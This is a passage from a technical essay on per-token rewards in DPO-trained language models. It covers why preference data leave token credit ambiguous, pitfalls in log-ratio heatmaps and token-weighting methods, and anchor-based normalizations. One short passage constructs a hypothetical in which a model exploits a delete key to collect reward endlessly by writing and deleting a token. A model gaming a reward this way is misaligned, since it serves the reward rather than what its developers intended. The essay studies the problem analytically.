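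In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) quantified this kind of comparison, though with prompted models instead of DPO-trained ones. They compared a Llama model that had information about a user, for example that it was morning, with the same model given an empty profile. They then replaced a word in a short text, such as "spaghetti" with "pancakes", and measured how much the log ratio changed at each position. The change at the replaced word was between 1.78 and 4.26 standard deviations above the average for its text, and larger than at any other word.

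The design favours this result, because every position before the edit has a change of exactly zero. A score in standard deviations also cannot exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ in a text of $n$ tokens, which is about 4.8 for the two dozen tokens of the breakfast example. If the log ratio changes at only one position, even a tiny change can reach that maximum. The scores therefore show where the log ratio changed most, but not how large the change was.

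### Colour scales

Chen and colleagues standardized their heatmap values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If we do this separately for each answer in the "Fun fact" example, the log ratios for the answer with the false claim, −1.105 and −0.823, become −1 and +1. The log ratios for the answer with the true claim, −1.105 and +1.177, also become −1 and +1. The two heatmaps are then identical, and the false claim has the colour of a good token.

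Longer responses don't produce such extreme cases, but values standardized within a response always add up to zero. A losing response therefore has the same total as a winning one, and the heatmap no longer shows the difference in total reward, which is the only difference the comparisons constrain. The standardized values also aren't per-token rewards in the sense used so far, because each token's value depends on later tokens.

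Standardizing the two answers together causes less distortion. It subtracts the common mean of −0.464 from every token's log ratio, then divides by the common standard deviation of 0.954. The division widens the gap between the two totals from 2 to 2.10, so the implied preference for the true answer rises from 88 to 89 per cent. Subtracting the negative mean adds 0.464 to every token, which would favor a longer answer simply for its length, because DPO sums log ratios instead of averaging them.

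Standardizing the log ratios also moves zero from the point where the two models agree to the average log ratio, so a token that training made less probable can appear as positive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their own method. Training on comparisons gives their scores only a relative meaning, so using them as absolute rewards can introduce errors.

A colour scale can hide differences even when the log ratios aren't standardized. If one token has a log ratio of 5 and the scale stretches to include it, differences of 0.3 between the other tokens become almost invisible. A scale that cuts off at 1 would show those differences but give the same shade to 1.1 and 5. A map can therefore look "nearly uniform" because of its scale or because of the model, and a reader needs the log ratios themselves to tell which.

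### Usefulness without a true reward

The strongest defence of these heatmaps accepts all this and treats the log ratio as a convention. Zhao and colleagues defend the choice because it is reproducible for a fixed pair of models and practical as a credit signal. The theorem does not rule out a useful convention. An editor who wants to stop false claims early might prefer a map that marks "Fun fact:" to one that marks only the falsehood, since the risk rises at the opening.

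The evidence from Zhao and colleagues concerns the usefulness of log ratios for training, though. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary DPO won 29.6 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers. Token weights computed once, early in training, raised this to 30.1 per cent, and weights that kept changing with the model raised it to 34.2 per cent. The weights use the size of the log ratio and ignore its sign, so a better win rate is no evidence that tokens coloured as negative are worse than those coloured as positive.

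A heatmap meant for finding errors should be tested on texts where the locations of the errors are known. The texts should be a random sample, not examples chosen because they look convincing. The test should also include a simpler map, such as one of each token's improbability under the reference model, because unusual words may stand out on both. If the simpler map finds the errors equally well, the log ratio doesn't help to find them.

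*SAEPO* (2026) contains a good template for such a test, although its scores come from a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features, and not from log ratios. A language model minimally edited single reasoning steps, introducing 304 errors and fixing 120. In a separate blind pass, the same model confirmed that each edit had the intended effect. On average, the scores of the edited tokens fell when the edit introduced an error and rose when it fixed one.

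The test also measured how often a model succeeded when it continued from each version. Introducing an error cut the average success rate from 0.74 to 0.17, while fixing one raised it only from 0.15 to 0.32. This measurement would suit log ratios particularly well, because they are supposed to track changes in a response's prospects. The continuations would have to come from the reference model, whose completions define the soft value. A full test would also have to check whether the edited tokens stand out from the rest of the response, since a person scanning a heatmap doesn't know where to look.

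*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It studies a critic, a network that estimates reward, trained to predict the same whole-response reward at every token. One test takes the lowest-scoring token in each failed response, and another corrupts one token of a correct solution and measures the change at every position. The critic carried information about which positions were wrong. But the paper distinguishes this sensitivity to position from fully interpretable credit for tokens, and the same caution should apply to log ratios that pass such a test.

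A heatmap also needs a rule for when a colour counts as an error, and zero is not a natural cutoff. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) judges each step of a mathematical solution by how much a reward model's score changes over that step. For each model, it uses the threshold and the way of measuring the change that worked best on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the benchmark for locating errors, so the results on the other three parts are the fairer test. A heatmap has the same weakness as the GSM8K results if its maker adjusts the cutoff until it marks the known errors.

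### What a caption should state

Some published captions already give much of the necessary information. *P2TPO* (2026), a paper on transcribing document pages, colours tokens by their training advantages instead of log ratios. According to its caption, red is negative and blue is positive, all the maps share a scale centred on zero, the colours stop changing beyond ±1, and the examples were selected.

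A heatmap of log ratios needs a few more details. The caption should name the trained checkpoint, the exact reference model and $\beta$, because the values depend on all three. It should explain any standardization, including which tokens went into the mean, and how the researchers chose the example. If they edited the text, they should mark the changed words. The total for each response should appear in numbers, since readers can't add up shades. For the two "Fun fact" answers, a caption could read:

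> Each token's colour shows $\beta\log\pi(a|s)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)$ with $\beta=1$, where $\pi$ is the final checkpoint and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which its training started. Red is negative, white is zero and blue is positive, on one linear scale that stops at ±2. The values are not standardized. The two answers differ only in the claim after "Fun fact:". The answer with the false claim totals −1.93, and the answer with the true claim totals +0.07. The prompt is a random draw from a held-out set. The values compare two models' probabilities, and preference data do not determine the reward of any single token.

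## Uses of per-token values that depend on the choice of potential

Training algorithms also use per-token values, and they update the model without anyone inspecting those values first. Whether the ambiguity does harm depends on the calculation. One can check by repeating the calculation with another reward from the same equivalence class. If the result changes, it depends partly on a choice of potential that preference data cannot determine. Skalse and colleagues use *ambiguity tolerance* for the ambiguity in the reward that does not affect an application's result.

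### Results that survive every shift

A potential shift lowers the total of every complete response to a prompt by $\Phi(x)$, so the choice of potential doesn't change which of eight answers to one question has the highest total. Comparisons of totals across prompts do depend on the potential, because each prompt has its own $\Phi(x)$. A developer who keeps only the training examples with a total above zero could get a different dataset after a shift.

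The choice of potential doesn't affect exact optimization of the undiscounted total reward, with or without the KL penalty. It also doesn't affect the average update of a standard policy-gradient method, which changes each token's probability in proportion to the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. A shift lowers this sum by $\Phi(s)$ whichever token the model chose at $s$, so it averages out of the gradient. With a finite number of samples, though, the shift can make the updates more or less noisy.

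Comparisons between policies pass for a similar reason. Let $J_\pi(s)$ be the ordinary expected sum of the remaining rewards when policy $\pi$ completes the prefix $s$. By the telescoping argument, a shift changes it to

$$J'_\pi(s)=J_\pi(s)-\Phi(s),$$

and the subtracted term is the same for every policy. Take the two-token example after a first B. A policy that always continues with A gets 0 under version 1, which puts the penalty on the second B, and +2.197 under version 2, which puts it on the first. A policy that always continues with B gets −2.197 and 0. The first policy is 2.197 better in both versions.

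*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves in Theorem 2 that, for processes with a discount factor below 1, the difference in value between any two policies is the same for every reward that explains the observed behaviour, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. Finding out which policy is better therefore doesn't require recovering a particular reward. The paper lists the tasks that do require one: evaluating policies under other dynamics or another discount factor, and interpreting the reward's structure. Reading a token heatmap is an example of such interpretation.

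The choice of potential can cause serious problems when the dynamics change. Suppose a developer takes token rewards from preference data and gives the model a delete key, with a reward of zero for each deletion. Writing B at the start and deleting it gives a total reward of 0 under version 1 and −2.197 under version 2. Version 3, the member with $\Phi(\text{B})=1$, gives +1 to a first B, −1 to an A after it and −3.197 to a second B. Under version 3, the model can write and delete B forever and receive a reward of 1 each time, even though all three versions predict the same choices between finished responses.

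### Discounts, cut-offs and limits

The table repeats five calculations under the three versions. Only the first gives the same answer throughout.

| Calculation | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that BA beats BB | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best first token with discount factor zero | tie | A | B |
| Probability that BA beats BB after clipping each reward to between −1 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
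| Token of BB with a reward below −1 | second B | first B | second B |
| Probability that AA beats BB with token weights 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

With a discount factor of zero, a learner looks only at the reward of the next token. It is indifferent between A and B under version 1, avoids B under version 2 and prefers it under version 3. A larger discount factor shrinks the effect without removing it. Under version 2, a first B followed by A is worth $-2.197(1-\gamma)$, so the learner avoids B for every $\gamma$ below 1. In general, a shift changes the discounted total of a response by

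$$-\Phi(x)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=2}^{T}\gamma^{t-2}\,\Phi(s_t).$$

Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the change can be large. For a response of 500 tokens, the coefficients on the potentials in the sum add up to 0.993, so the change is almost a full weighted average of the potentials along the response, and nothing in the preference data limits how large those potentials are.

Cutting the sum off has a similar effect. The sum of the first $n$ token rewards changes by $\Phi(s_{n+1})-\Phi(x)$, which depends on where the cut falls. This also affects any score of an unfinished response, such as one a search procedure uses to drop weak candidates early. After one token, such a procedure scores A and B equally under version 1 but scores A 2.197 higher than B under version 2. The developer can fix this by adding the expected remaining reward $J_\pi(s)$ to the partial sum. $J_\pi(s)$ falls by $\Phi(s)$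 when the partial sum rises by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. This works only if the partial sum and $J_\pi(s)$ come from the same member of the class.

Developers clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, to keep single extreme values from dominating an update. Clipping weakens the penalty on BB equally under versions 1 and 2, but removes it under version 3, where the second B's −3.197 becomes −1 and the first B's +1 cancels it. A calculation can therefore fail even when two versions agree, and a single disagreement is enough to show that it fails.

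A threshold on single tokens fails more directly. With a cut-off of −1, version 2 flags a B in first position even in BA, a response that readers like as much as any other, while version 1 flags nothing in BA.

### Weighted sums

Many recent training methods multiply each token's log ratio by a weight before adding up the response, so that important tokens count for more. Suppose the first token of every response has weight 0.5 and the second has weight 1.5. Under version 1, the weighted total of BB is $1.5\times(-\ln 9)=-\ln 27$. AA, which still has zero, then beats BB with probability

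$$\frac{1}{1+1/27}=\frac{27}{28}.$$

Version 2 puts the penalty on the token with the smaller weight. The weighted total is $0.5\times(-\ln 9)=-\ln 3$, so AA wins with probability 3/4, whereas readers prefer it with probability 9/10. Version 2 also gives BA a weighted total of +2.197, so BA beats AA nine times in ten, although readers like the two equally.

The reason is that the weighted potentials no longer telescope. A shift changes the weighted total by

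$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-w_1\Phi(x)+\sum_{t=2}^{T}(w_{t-1}-w_t)\,\Phi(s_t).$$

Each potential inside the response cancels only if the tokens on either side of it have equal weights. The prompt's potential cancels between two responses only if their first tokens have equal weights. Discounting is the special case $w_t=\gamma^{t-1}$.

The weights matter even in DPO training, which involves only one member of the class, the log ratio, because they change which model training produces. With unlimited comparisons of all four responses, ordinary DPO would produce a model that starts with B 36 per cent of the time. Minimizing the DPO loss with weights of 0.5 on the first token and 1.5 on the second produces one that starts with B 19 per cent of the time and writes AA 2.6 times as often as BA, even though readers have no preference between those two responses and the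 reference model gives them equal probability. For the two to tie in the weighted sum, a negative value on the first B, which counts only half, has to cancel a positive value on the A after it, which counts one and a half times. The first B's log ratio must therefore be far more negative than under ordinary DPO.

### What token-weighting methods assume

Se-DPO is the most explicit about the problem. Zhao and colleagues train with the loss

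$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t c_t^{w}\,\ell_t^{w}-\sum_t c_t^{l}\,\ell_t^{l}\Big),$$

where $\ell_t$ is a token's log ratio, $c_t$ is its credit, and $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected responses. For roughly the first 4 per cent of training, every credit is 1. After that, a small neural network computes each credit from two inputs, the absolute log ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. Dividing by the response's mean credit keeps the average at 1. The network learns alongside the language model, from the same loss and the same labels, so it brings in no new information about what readers thought of any token. Training takes about 7 per cent longer than with DPO.

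To justify these inputs theoretically, Zhao and colleagues assume that each log ratio is a true token reward plus independent noise. They show that the variance of the weighted sum, for a fixed amount of signal, is smallest when each token's weight is proportional to its absolute true reward divided by the variance of its noise. The proof is correct, but it starts from a true token reward that preferences don't identify. For BB with equal noise on both tokens, the formula gives all the weight to the second B under version 1 and all of it to the first under version 2. With the log ratio in place of the true reward, the weights are 0.35 and 1.65.

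Zhao and colleagues adopt the log ratio as a convention, so they do not claim that the method is invariant to potential shifts. The convention makes the inputs reproducible but doesn't make the weights optimal in any wider sense.

A second difficulty appears in a footnote. The derivation replaces the single penalty strength $\beta$ with a separate $\beta_t$ at each position and solves each position as its own problem. The solution has the form

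$$r_t=\beta_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}+\beta_t\log Z_t,$$

where $Z_t$ is a normalizer that depends on the prefix. Ordinary DPO has only one normalizer per prompt, and it cancels. Here the two responses have different prefixes once they diverge, so their normalizers generally don't cancel. Zhao and colleagues admit this and call their loss a "principled approximation". They argue that keeping the mean credit at 1 prevents the leftover terms from growing through a general increase in the credits. That limits the error, but gives no estimate of how large it is.

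Solving each position separately also amounts to using a discount factor of zero, because only the token's own reward counts. This is harmless for the log ratio under a uniform $\beta$, because its soft values are zero at every prefix, but it generally gives the wrong policy for any other member of the class.

The derivation also seems to invert the credit. Zhao and colleagues define credit as $c_t=\beta/\beta_t$, so a token with high credit has a weaker penalty and more freedom to depart from the reference model. Substituting this into the equation above divides the log ratio by the credit, but the training loss multiplies by it. By the paper's own equations, a large weight in the loss therefore corresponds to a stricter penalty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, derive a weighted loss of the same form and interpret a large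 weight the same way. They argue that important tokens need tighter control because the incentive to over-optimize them is strongest.

Huang and colleagues instead weight each token by attention, meaning how strongly the reference model draws on that token when it is prompted to judge which response is better. In one of their models, words such as "True", "No" and "Neutral" have the highest average weights. A potential shift can't change these weights, because they don't depend on any reward. But the loss still multiplies log ratios by them, so the weighted sum doesn't telescope.

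An earlier method, introduced in *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), assumes that a token-level reward model already exists. In practice, it uses the log ratio of a previously trained DPO model. If a token's value is $\hat r$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, the token has weight $1+\alpha\hat r$ in a preferred response and $1-\alpha\hat r$ in a rejected one. The rule treats a token with a positive value as good and one with a negative value as bad, wherever it occurs, so it relies on a sign that preferences never identify. In BB, the first B would have weight $1+2.197\alpha$ under version 2 and $1-\alpha$ under version 3.

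Zhu and colleagues also have normalizers that don't cancel. They drop them, citing a theorem that this leaves the direction of improvement unchanged because the normalizers don't depend on the model being trained and the logistic function is increasing. This is true for one comparison with one label, where the best fit pushes the difference as far as possible. If readers disagree, the best fit sets the difference to a finite value. With a nine-to-one split, the weighted difference plus the normalizer term should equal $\ln 9$, so leaving that term out changes the target for the model.

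Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduce SePO in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. They train a small model with DPO and use its log ratios to rank the tokens within each response. A larger model then trains only on the top 30 per cent of tokens in preferred responses and the bottom 30 per cent in rejected ones. They assume that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, and conclude that the log ratio marks each token's contribution. But every member of the class satisfies this assumption, and their proof shows only that the log ratio is one valid way to divide the total. For example, selecting the lower-valued half of BB would keep the second B under version 1 and the first under version 2.

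TLRS-DPO depends on the zero point of the token log ratios as well as their ranking. Ji and Wan convert the log ratios of a rejected response into non-negative risk scores, for instance by setting negative values to zero. They then penalize tokens whose score reaches the response's median score plus a multiple of the typical deviation from it. If more than half of the log ratios are negative, setting them to zero makes the median, the typical deviation and therefore the threshold zero. Every token then reaches the threshold, and the penalty falls on every token with a positive log ratio, however small. Ji and Wan also allow a smoother conversion that avoids this problem, but it still uses the log ratio's scale and zero point to define risk.

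### Better scores and correct credit

Zhao and colleagues tested Se-DPO on four pairings of a language model with a reward model that ranked the training responses. The table gives the results for DPO, TGDPO and Se-DPO, in that order. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of answers that a judging model prefers to those of an older GPT-4 model. MT-Bench scores are average grades out of 10.

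| Language model and ranker | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 43.9 / 47.2 | 30.4 / 34.3 / 42.6 | 8.0 / 8.0 / 7.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 42.5 / 50.6 | 36.2 / 40.5 / 43.3 | 8.2 / 7.9 / 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 35.8 / 34.2 | 23.2 / 25.4 / 28.8 | 7.9 / 8.1 / 8.3 |
| Gemma 2, 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 43.0 / 44.4 | 26.4 / 30.7 / 29.6 | 8.0 / 8.1 / 7.9 |

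Se-DPO beats DPO on both win rates in every row, by as much as 12.2 points. The scores for DPO and TGDPO match to the decimal those published by Zhu and colleagues, so they probably don't come from new runs. Length explains only part of the gain. In the second row, Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 are a fifth longer than DPO's, but it still leads by 9.2 points after a correction for length.

The larger model's MT-Bench grades fall, from 8.2 to 6.9 in the second row. With the PairRM ranker, Se-DPO scored 9.62 for writing but only 3.90 for mathematics, where one wrong token can ruin an answer and accurate credit should help most. Zhao and colleagues leave this trade-off for later work.

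These results are good evidence that Se-DPO works for training models on open-ended requests, but weak evidence that its weights measure which tokens readers liked or disliked. A weighting rule can raise a score in other ways, such as by changing how far training effectively goes. When Zhu and colleagues trained DPO until its loss stopped falling, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7 to 30.7 per cent, barely above the 30.6 per cent of the model before preference training. Token weights change the size of the updates, which could change a score regardless of which tokens they favour.

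Token weights can also affect response length. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a test in which all tokens in a response have the same weight, so the weights only even out the influence of long and short responses and contain no information about individual tokens. Compared with DPO, this shortened the answers by 372 on average, lowered the plain win rate by 10 per cent and raised the length-corrected win rate by 9.3 per cent. A reader who saw only the length-corrected win rate might have wrongly attributed the improvement to the choice of tokens.

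Methods that interpret a token's log ratio in opposite ways also report gains. When a token in a rejected response has a positive log ratio, TGDPO treats the token as good and penalizes it less, while TLRS-DPO treats it as a risk and penalizes it more. TGDPO takes the log ratio from a finished DPO model and TLRS-DPO takes it from the model being trained, so each rule could be useful in its own setting. But the two interpretations can't both be correct accounts of what readers thought of the token.

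The scores also depend little on the exact token values. Zhu and colleagues computed TGDPO's weights from two DPO models, one trained with $\beta=0.1$ and the other with $\beta=0.01$. The two models won 34.8 and 41.7 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. With their log ratios as weights, TGDPO won 42.8 and 43.9 per cent, and 34.3 per cent on Arena-Hard in both cases. Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness, which is an advantage for a training method, but it also means that benchmark scores barely distinguish one set of token values from another.

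A weighting rule can also change the overall strength of the penalty. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) compare the direction of the update from each rejected token with that from the preferred response, and reduce the token's penalty if the two conflict. Their formula keeps every weight on a rejected token between 0.27 and 0.73, while tokens in preferred responses keep a weight of 1, so the method weakens the penalty on rejected responses overall as well as redistributing it. Across 11 benchmarks, it improved on DPO by an average of 0.97 points and on the strongest competing method by 0.65. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the weaker penalty from that of the choice of tokens. Training with the same weights shuffled among the tokens of each rejected response would help to distinguish them. Even if the choice of tokens explained the whole gain, the weights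 wouldn't show which tokens led readers to reject a response, because they measure interference between updates, and a token can interfere very little without being the reason for the rejection.

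## Anchors and normalizations that select one per-token reward

Methods that weight tokens by their log ratios take the sign and zero point of those values from DPO, but preference data determine neither. An analyst who needs one number per token can instead choose and state a *normalization*, a rule that picks exactly one member of every equivalence class. Economists have used normalizations since the 1980s to infer what people value from records of their decisions.

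### One condition at each prefix

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* introduces a method called GenPQR, which works with a broad family of these rules. The analyst chooses weights $\mu(a|s)$ over the next tokens, which sum to one, and a number $g(s)$ for each unfinished prefix. The rewards must then satisfy

$$\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)$$

at every unfinished prefix. If $\mu$ gives all its weight to one token, the rule fixes that token's reward, and the token is an *anchor*. Equal weights with $g(s)=0$ make the rewards at each prefix sum to zero.

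The equivalence class has one free number for each unfinished prefix, and the rule imposes one equation at each. To check that the equations have exactly one solution, take any member $r_0$ of the class and shift it by a potential $\Phi$. The condition becomes

$$\Phi(s)=\sum_a \mu(a|s)\big[r_0(s,a)+\Phi(s')\big]-g(s).$$

If responses have a maximum length, this equation determines the potential backwards from the finished responses, as DPO's condition does. GenPQR's theorem covers endless processes, where a discount factor below 1 guarantees a unique solution. In text, the length limit guarantees one.

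When $g(s)=0$, the potential $\Phi(s)$ is the average sum of the remaining rewards if $\mu$ writes the rest of the response. Substituting it into the shift gives

$$r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R\,\big|\,s,a\big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R\,\big|\,s\big].$$

The first term is the average total when $a$ comes next and all later tokens are sampled from $\mu$. The second is the average total when the next token is also sampled from $\mu$. Choosing this kind of normalization therefore means choosing the $\mu$ used to complete the response. Unlimited comparisons determine the result, because it depends only on differences between the totals of complete responses.

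The classical pipeline puts the whole score on the last token, which is also a normalization but imposes different conditions. It gives zero reward to every token that leaves the response unfinished. A tree with $N$ unfinished prefixes has $N-1$ such tokens, each giving one condition, and fixing the constant for the prompt gives the remaining one.

### From bus engines to Deep PQR

The anchor comes from econometrics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes its use in John Rust's 1987 model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. The anchor in that model is the action "replace the engine". The economist specifies its payoff in advance, as the cost of a new engine, instead of estimating it from the manager's decisions.

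Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that choices alone determine the reward only up to a function of the state, and that knowing the reward for one action in every state removes this ambiguity. Economists explain varied choices by random influences that only the chooser can see, while machine-learning researchers often assume that the chooser values variety for its own sake. Kang proves that, with suitable constants, both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, so the economists' result applies to both.

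Kang also gives a proof that doubles as a recipe. For text, it starts from the log ratios $\ell(s,a)$ of an exactly optimal DPO model. If the anchor token $b$ has zero reward, its log ratio contains only the change in soft value, so

$$V(s)=V(sb)-\ell(s,b),$$

where $sb$ is the prefix $s$ followed by $b$. Appending the anchor again and again until the response ends gives the soft value at $s$. The reward of any other token is then $\ell(s,a)+V(s)-V(s')$.

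In the two-token example, anchoring A at zero gives $V(\text{B})=-0.588$ and $V(x)=-0.251$. The first B has a log ratio of −0.336, so its reward is $-0.336-0.251+0.588$, which is zero apart from rounding. So an analyst can convert a complete set of log ratios to an anchored reward without new data.

In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) used anchors with neural networks. Their method estimates the policy, then the Q-values, then the reward. They assume that one action has a known reward in every state. Their typical example is doing nothing, since a firm that doesn't enter a market earns nothing from it. The known reward fixes the free offset in the Q-values, which could otherwise leave the recovered reward wrong by a potential shift.

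GenPQR keeps the first step and replaces the rest with a standard calculation. It treats the log-policy minus $g$ as a provisional reward and estimates the Q-values of $\mu$ under that reward by repeated regression. It then subtracts their $\mu$-average at each state and adds $g$ back. An analyst can therefore change the normalization without re-estimating the policy.

### The four responses under four rules

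In the two-token example, AA, AB and BA have equal totals and BB has 2.197 less. The first three numerical columns below use $g(s)=0$.

| Token | Anchor A | Anchor B | Sum to zero | DPO log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as first token | 0 | +2.197 | +0.549 | +0.251 |
| B as first token | 0 | 0 | −0.549 | −0.336 |
| A after A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B after A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A after B | 0 | +2.197 | +1.099 | +0.588 |
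| B after B | −2.197 | 0 | −1.099 | −1.609 |

All four columns predict the same choices. With A as the anchor, the only bad token is the repeated B. With B as the anchor, no token is bad, and a first A gets a reward of 2.197 because the hypothetical writer would otherwise have produced BB.

Version 2, which penalizes the first B and rewards an A after it, needs an anchor that changes from A at the prompt to B after a first B, which GenPQR allows. Every member of the class satisfies some rule in the family, because the analyst can set $g(s)$ to that member's average. The family therefore doesn't single out a member until the analyst chooses $\mu$ and $g$.

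DPO's condition fixes an average of exponentials rather than a weighted sum of rewards, so it is not affine. Under the reference model, the plain averages of the log ratios are −0.043 at the prompt, zero after A and −0.511 after B. These could serve as $g(s)$, but an analyst can calculate them only after finding the log ratios.

The shortcut of subtracting the plain average from the log ratios at each prefix makes them sum to zero, but the resulting reward is no longer in the equivalence class. The two tokens after B get the correct ±1.099, while the first tokens get ±0.294 instead of ±0.549. The centred values imply that BA beats AA 62.5 per cent of the time, although readers like the two equally. GenPQR avoids this error by centring Q-values, which include the later rewards.

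### What could serve as an anchor in text

A firm can stay out of a market, but a language model has no ordinary token for doing nothing, because each one changes the text. If the anchor were the word "the", the hypothetical writer would repeat "the" until it reached the length limit, and the value of "Canberra" would depend on how readers compare two meaningless strings.

Stopping comes closest to doing nothing. If the end token is the anchor, the reward of any other token is

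$$r(s,a)=\ell(s,a)-\ell(s,\text{end})+\ell(s',\text{end}).$$

This equals the total reward of the response that stops right after $a$ minus that of the response that stops right before $a$. The definition is appealing because people could compare those two texts.

It doesn't isolate errors, though. Suppose "The capital is" has a total of −4 as a complete answer, "The capital is Sydney" has −2, and "The capital is Canberra" has zero. Subtracting the first total from the other two gives "Sydney" a reward of +2 and "Canberra" +4. The false name gets a positive reward because a false sentence still scores higher than an incomplete one.

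The end token is also a statistically poor anchor. Preference datasets contain few answers that break off mid-sentence, so a model's probability of stopping there is mostly extrapolation. With $\beta=0.1$, a rise in that probability from one in 100 million to one in 10 million changes the soft value by 0.23, as much as a tenfold change in the probability of an ordinary word.

GenPQR's error bound contains the square root of the largest ratio between $\mu$ and the observed policy. For an anchor that appears once in 100 million choices, that factor is 10,000. In the same paper's simulations, observed anchor choices fell from about 6,400 to 800 as the number of actions rose from 5 to 40. At 40 actions, Deep PQR, which learns its anchor values only from anchor choices, had a mean squared error above 4, while GenPQR stayed below 0.5 by learning from all choices. These simulations used far fewer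 actions than a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

Averaging over the reference model's choices avoids rare events. With $\mu=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $g(s)=0$, a token with a reward of zero is as good, on average, as letting the reference model choose. The reward is then the ordinary advantage, which doesn't depend on $\beta$ for given preferences. In the two-token example, this normalization gives the sum-to-zero column because the reference model is uniform.

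The per-token rewards still depend on the reference model. If that model repeated B 99 per cent of the time, the first B would get a reward of −1.088 and the second −0.022, instead of −0.549 and −1.099. Estimating the averages by sampling 16 completions at each of 500 prefixes requires generating and scoring 8,000 completions for one response. Learning the averages by regression, as GenPQR does, takes less computation but adds an approximation.

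The uniform average works well with two tokens but badly with a real vocabulary. If each of 32,000 tokens is equally likely at every step, a text runs for about 32,000 random tokens on average before the end token is drawn. Whether such a text began with "Canberra" or "Sydney" would hardly affect a reader's opinion of it. Nearly all the credit would probably fall on the end token, since only that token prevents the gibberish. The rule would then give almost the same result as putting the whole score at the end.

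GenPQR can also estimate $g(s)$ from a second dataset that records rewards without the actions that produced them. In a simulation with 20 actions, the mean squared error was 0.443 with an anchor and 0.210 with 5,000 additional trajectories of this kind. For text, the second dataset would have to record the average reward of the next token at each prefix, which comparisons of complete responses don't provide.

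### Rewards from raw logits

Some methods read a reward directly from a language model's logits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, treat the logits as Q-values and compute

$$\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\sum_{a'}e^{\hat Q(s',a')/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a temperature. The model needs no preference data, only ordinary training to predict the next token. They call the result the endogenous reward, because it comes from inside the model.

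Their Proposition 1 is that the logits are one solution to a standard problem of inferring rewards from demonstrations. The free offset in the logits gives others, whose rewards differ by potential shifts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves out these other solutions when it describes the logits as representing the optimal Q-function for that objective. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) also overlooks the offset. It argues that the logits approximate the Q-values because the optimal policy is a softmax of Q-values and a language model is a softmax of logits.

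Next-token training has no target for the offset. The gradient of its loss with respect to the logits at a prefix sums to zero over the vocabulary, so in a lookup table, plain gradient descent leaves the average logit at each prefix at its initial value.

Suppose a lookup table learns from a writer who follows the optimal policy of the two-token example, with $\alpha=1$. If all logits start at zero, the formula gives the first B −1.498 and the second B −1.099. If both logits after B start at 3, the first B gets −4.498 and the second +1.901. The two tables assign the same probability to every response. In a real network, the offsets come from the same weights as the probabilities and may follow some pattern, but nothing in the training loss favors a pattern that matches the soft values.

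Li and colleagues concede that the true reward can't be recovered even from full knowledge of the expert's policy. Their guarantee covers only comparisons of complete responses, where the intermediate offsets cancel and the total reward of a response is $\alpha\log\hat\pi(y|x)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt. They also say that $\hat r$ and the plain log probability lead to the same optimal policy and value function. They are right about the policy but not the value function, because the log probability has a soft value of zero at every prefix and $\hat r$ generally doesn't.

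Their main tests use sums as well. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer picks the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 70.2 per cent. The best training-free alternative with the same model averaged 64.6, and the best of four trained reward models 70.1. Offsets after the prompt would not change the RM-Bench result, so it provides no evidence about single tokens. Reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward raised a mathematics model's average on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

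The offset causes a practical problem for researchers who train logits to be Q-values. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, consider a reward of zero everywhere. The reference model is then already optimal, but its raw logits generally violate the Bellman equation, so training would begin by correcting offsets and could disturb a policy that needs no change. They therefore measure both the logits and the logarithms of their softmax denominators relative to the reference model:

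$$\beta\big(z(s,a)-z_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\big)=r(s,a)+\beta\big(v(s')-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s')\big).$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits and $v(s)$ for the logarithm of the denominator at $s$, and the last bracket is set to zero after a finished response. If $r$ is zero, the reference model's logits satisfy the equation. ShiQ's offsets have a meaning because the loss fits them to a reward that the developer supplies, whereas next-token prediction involves no such reward.

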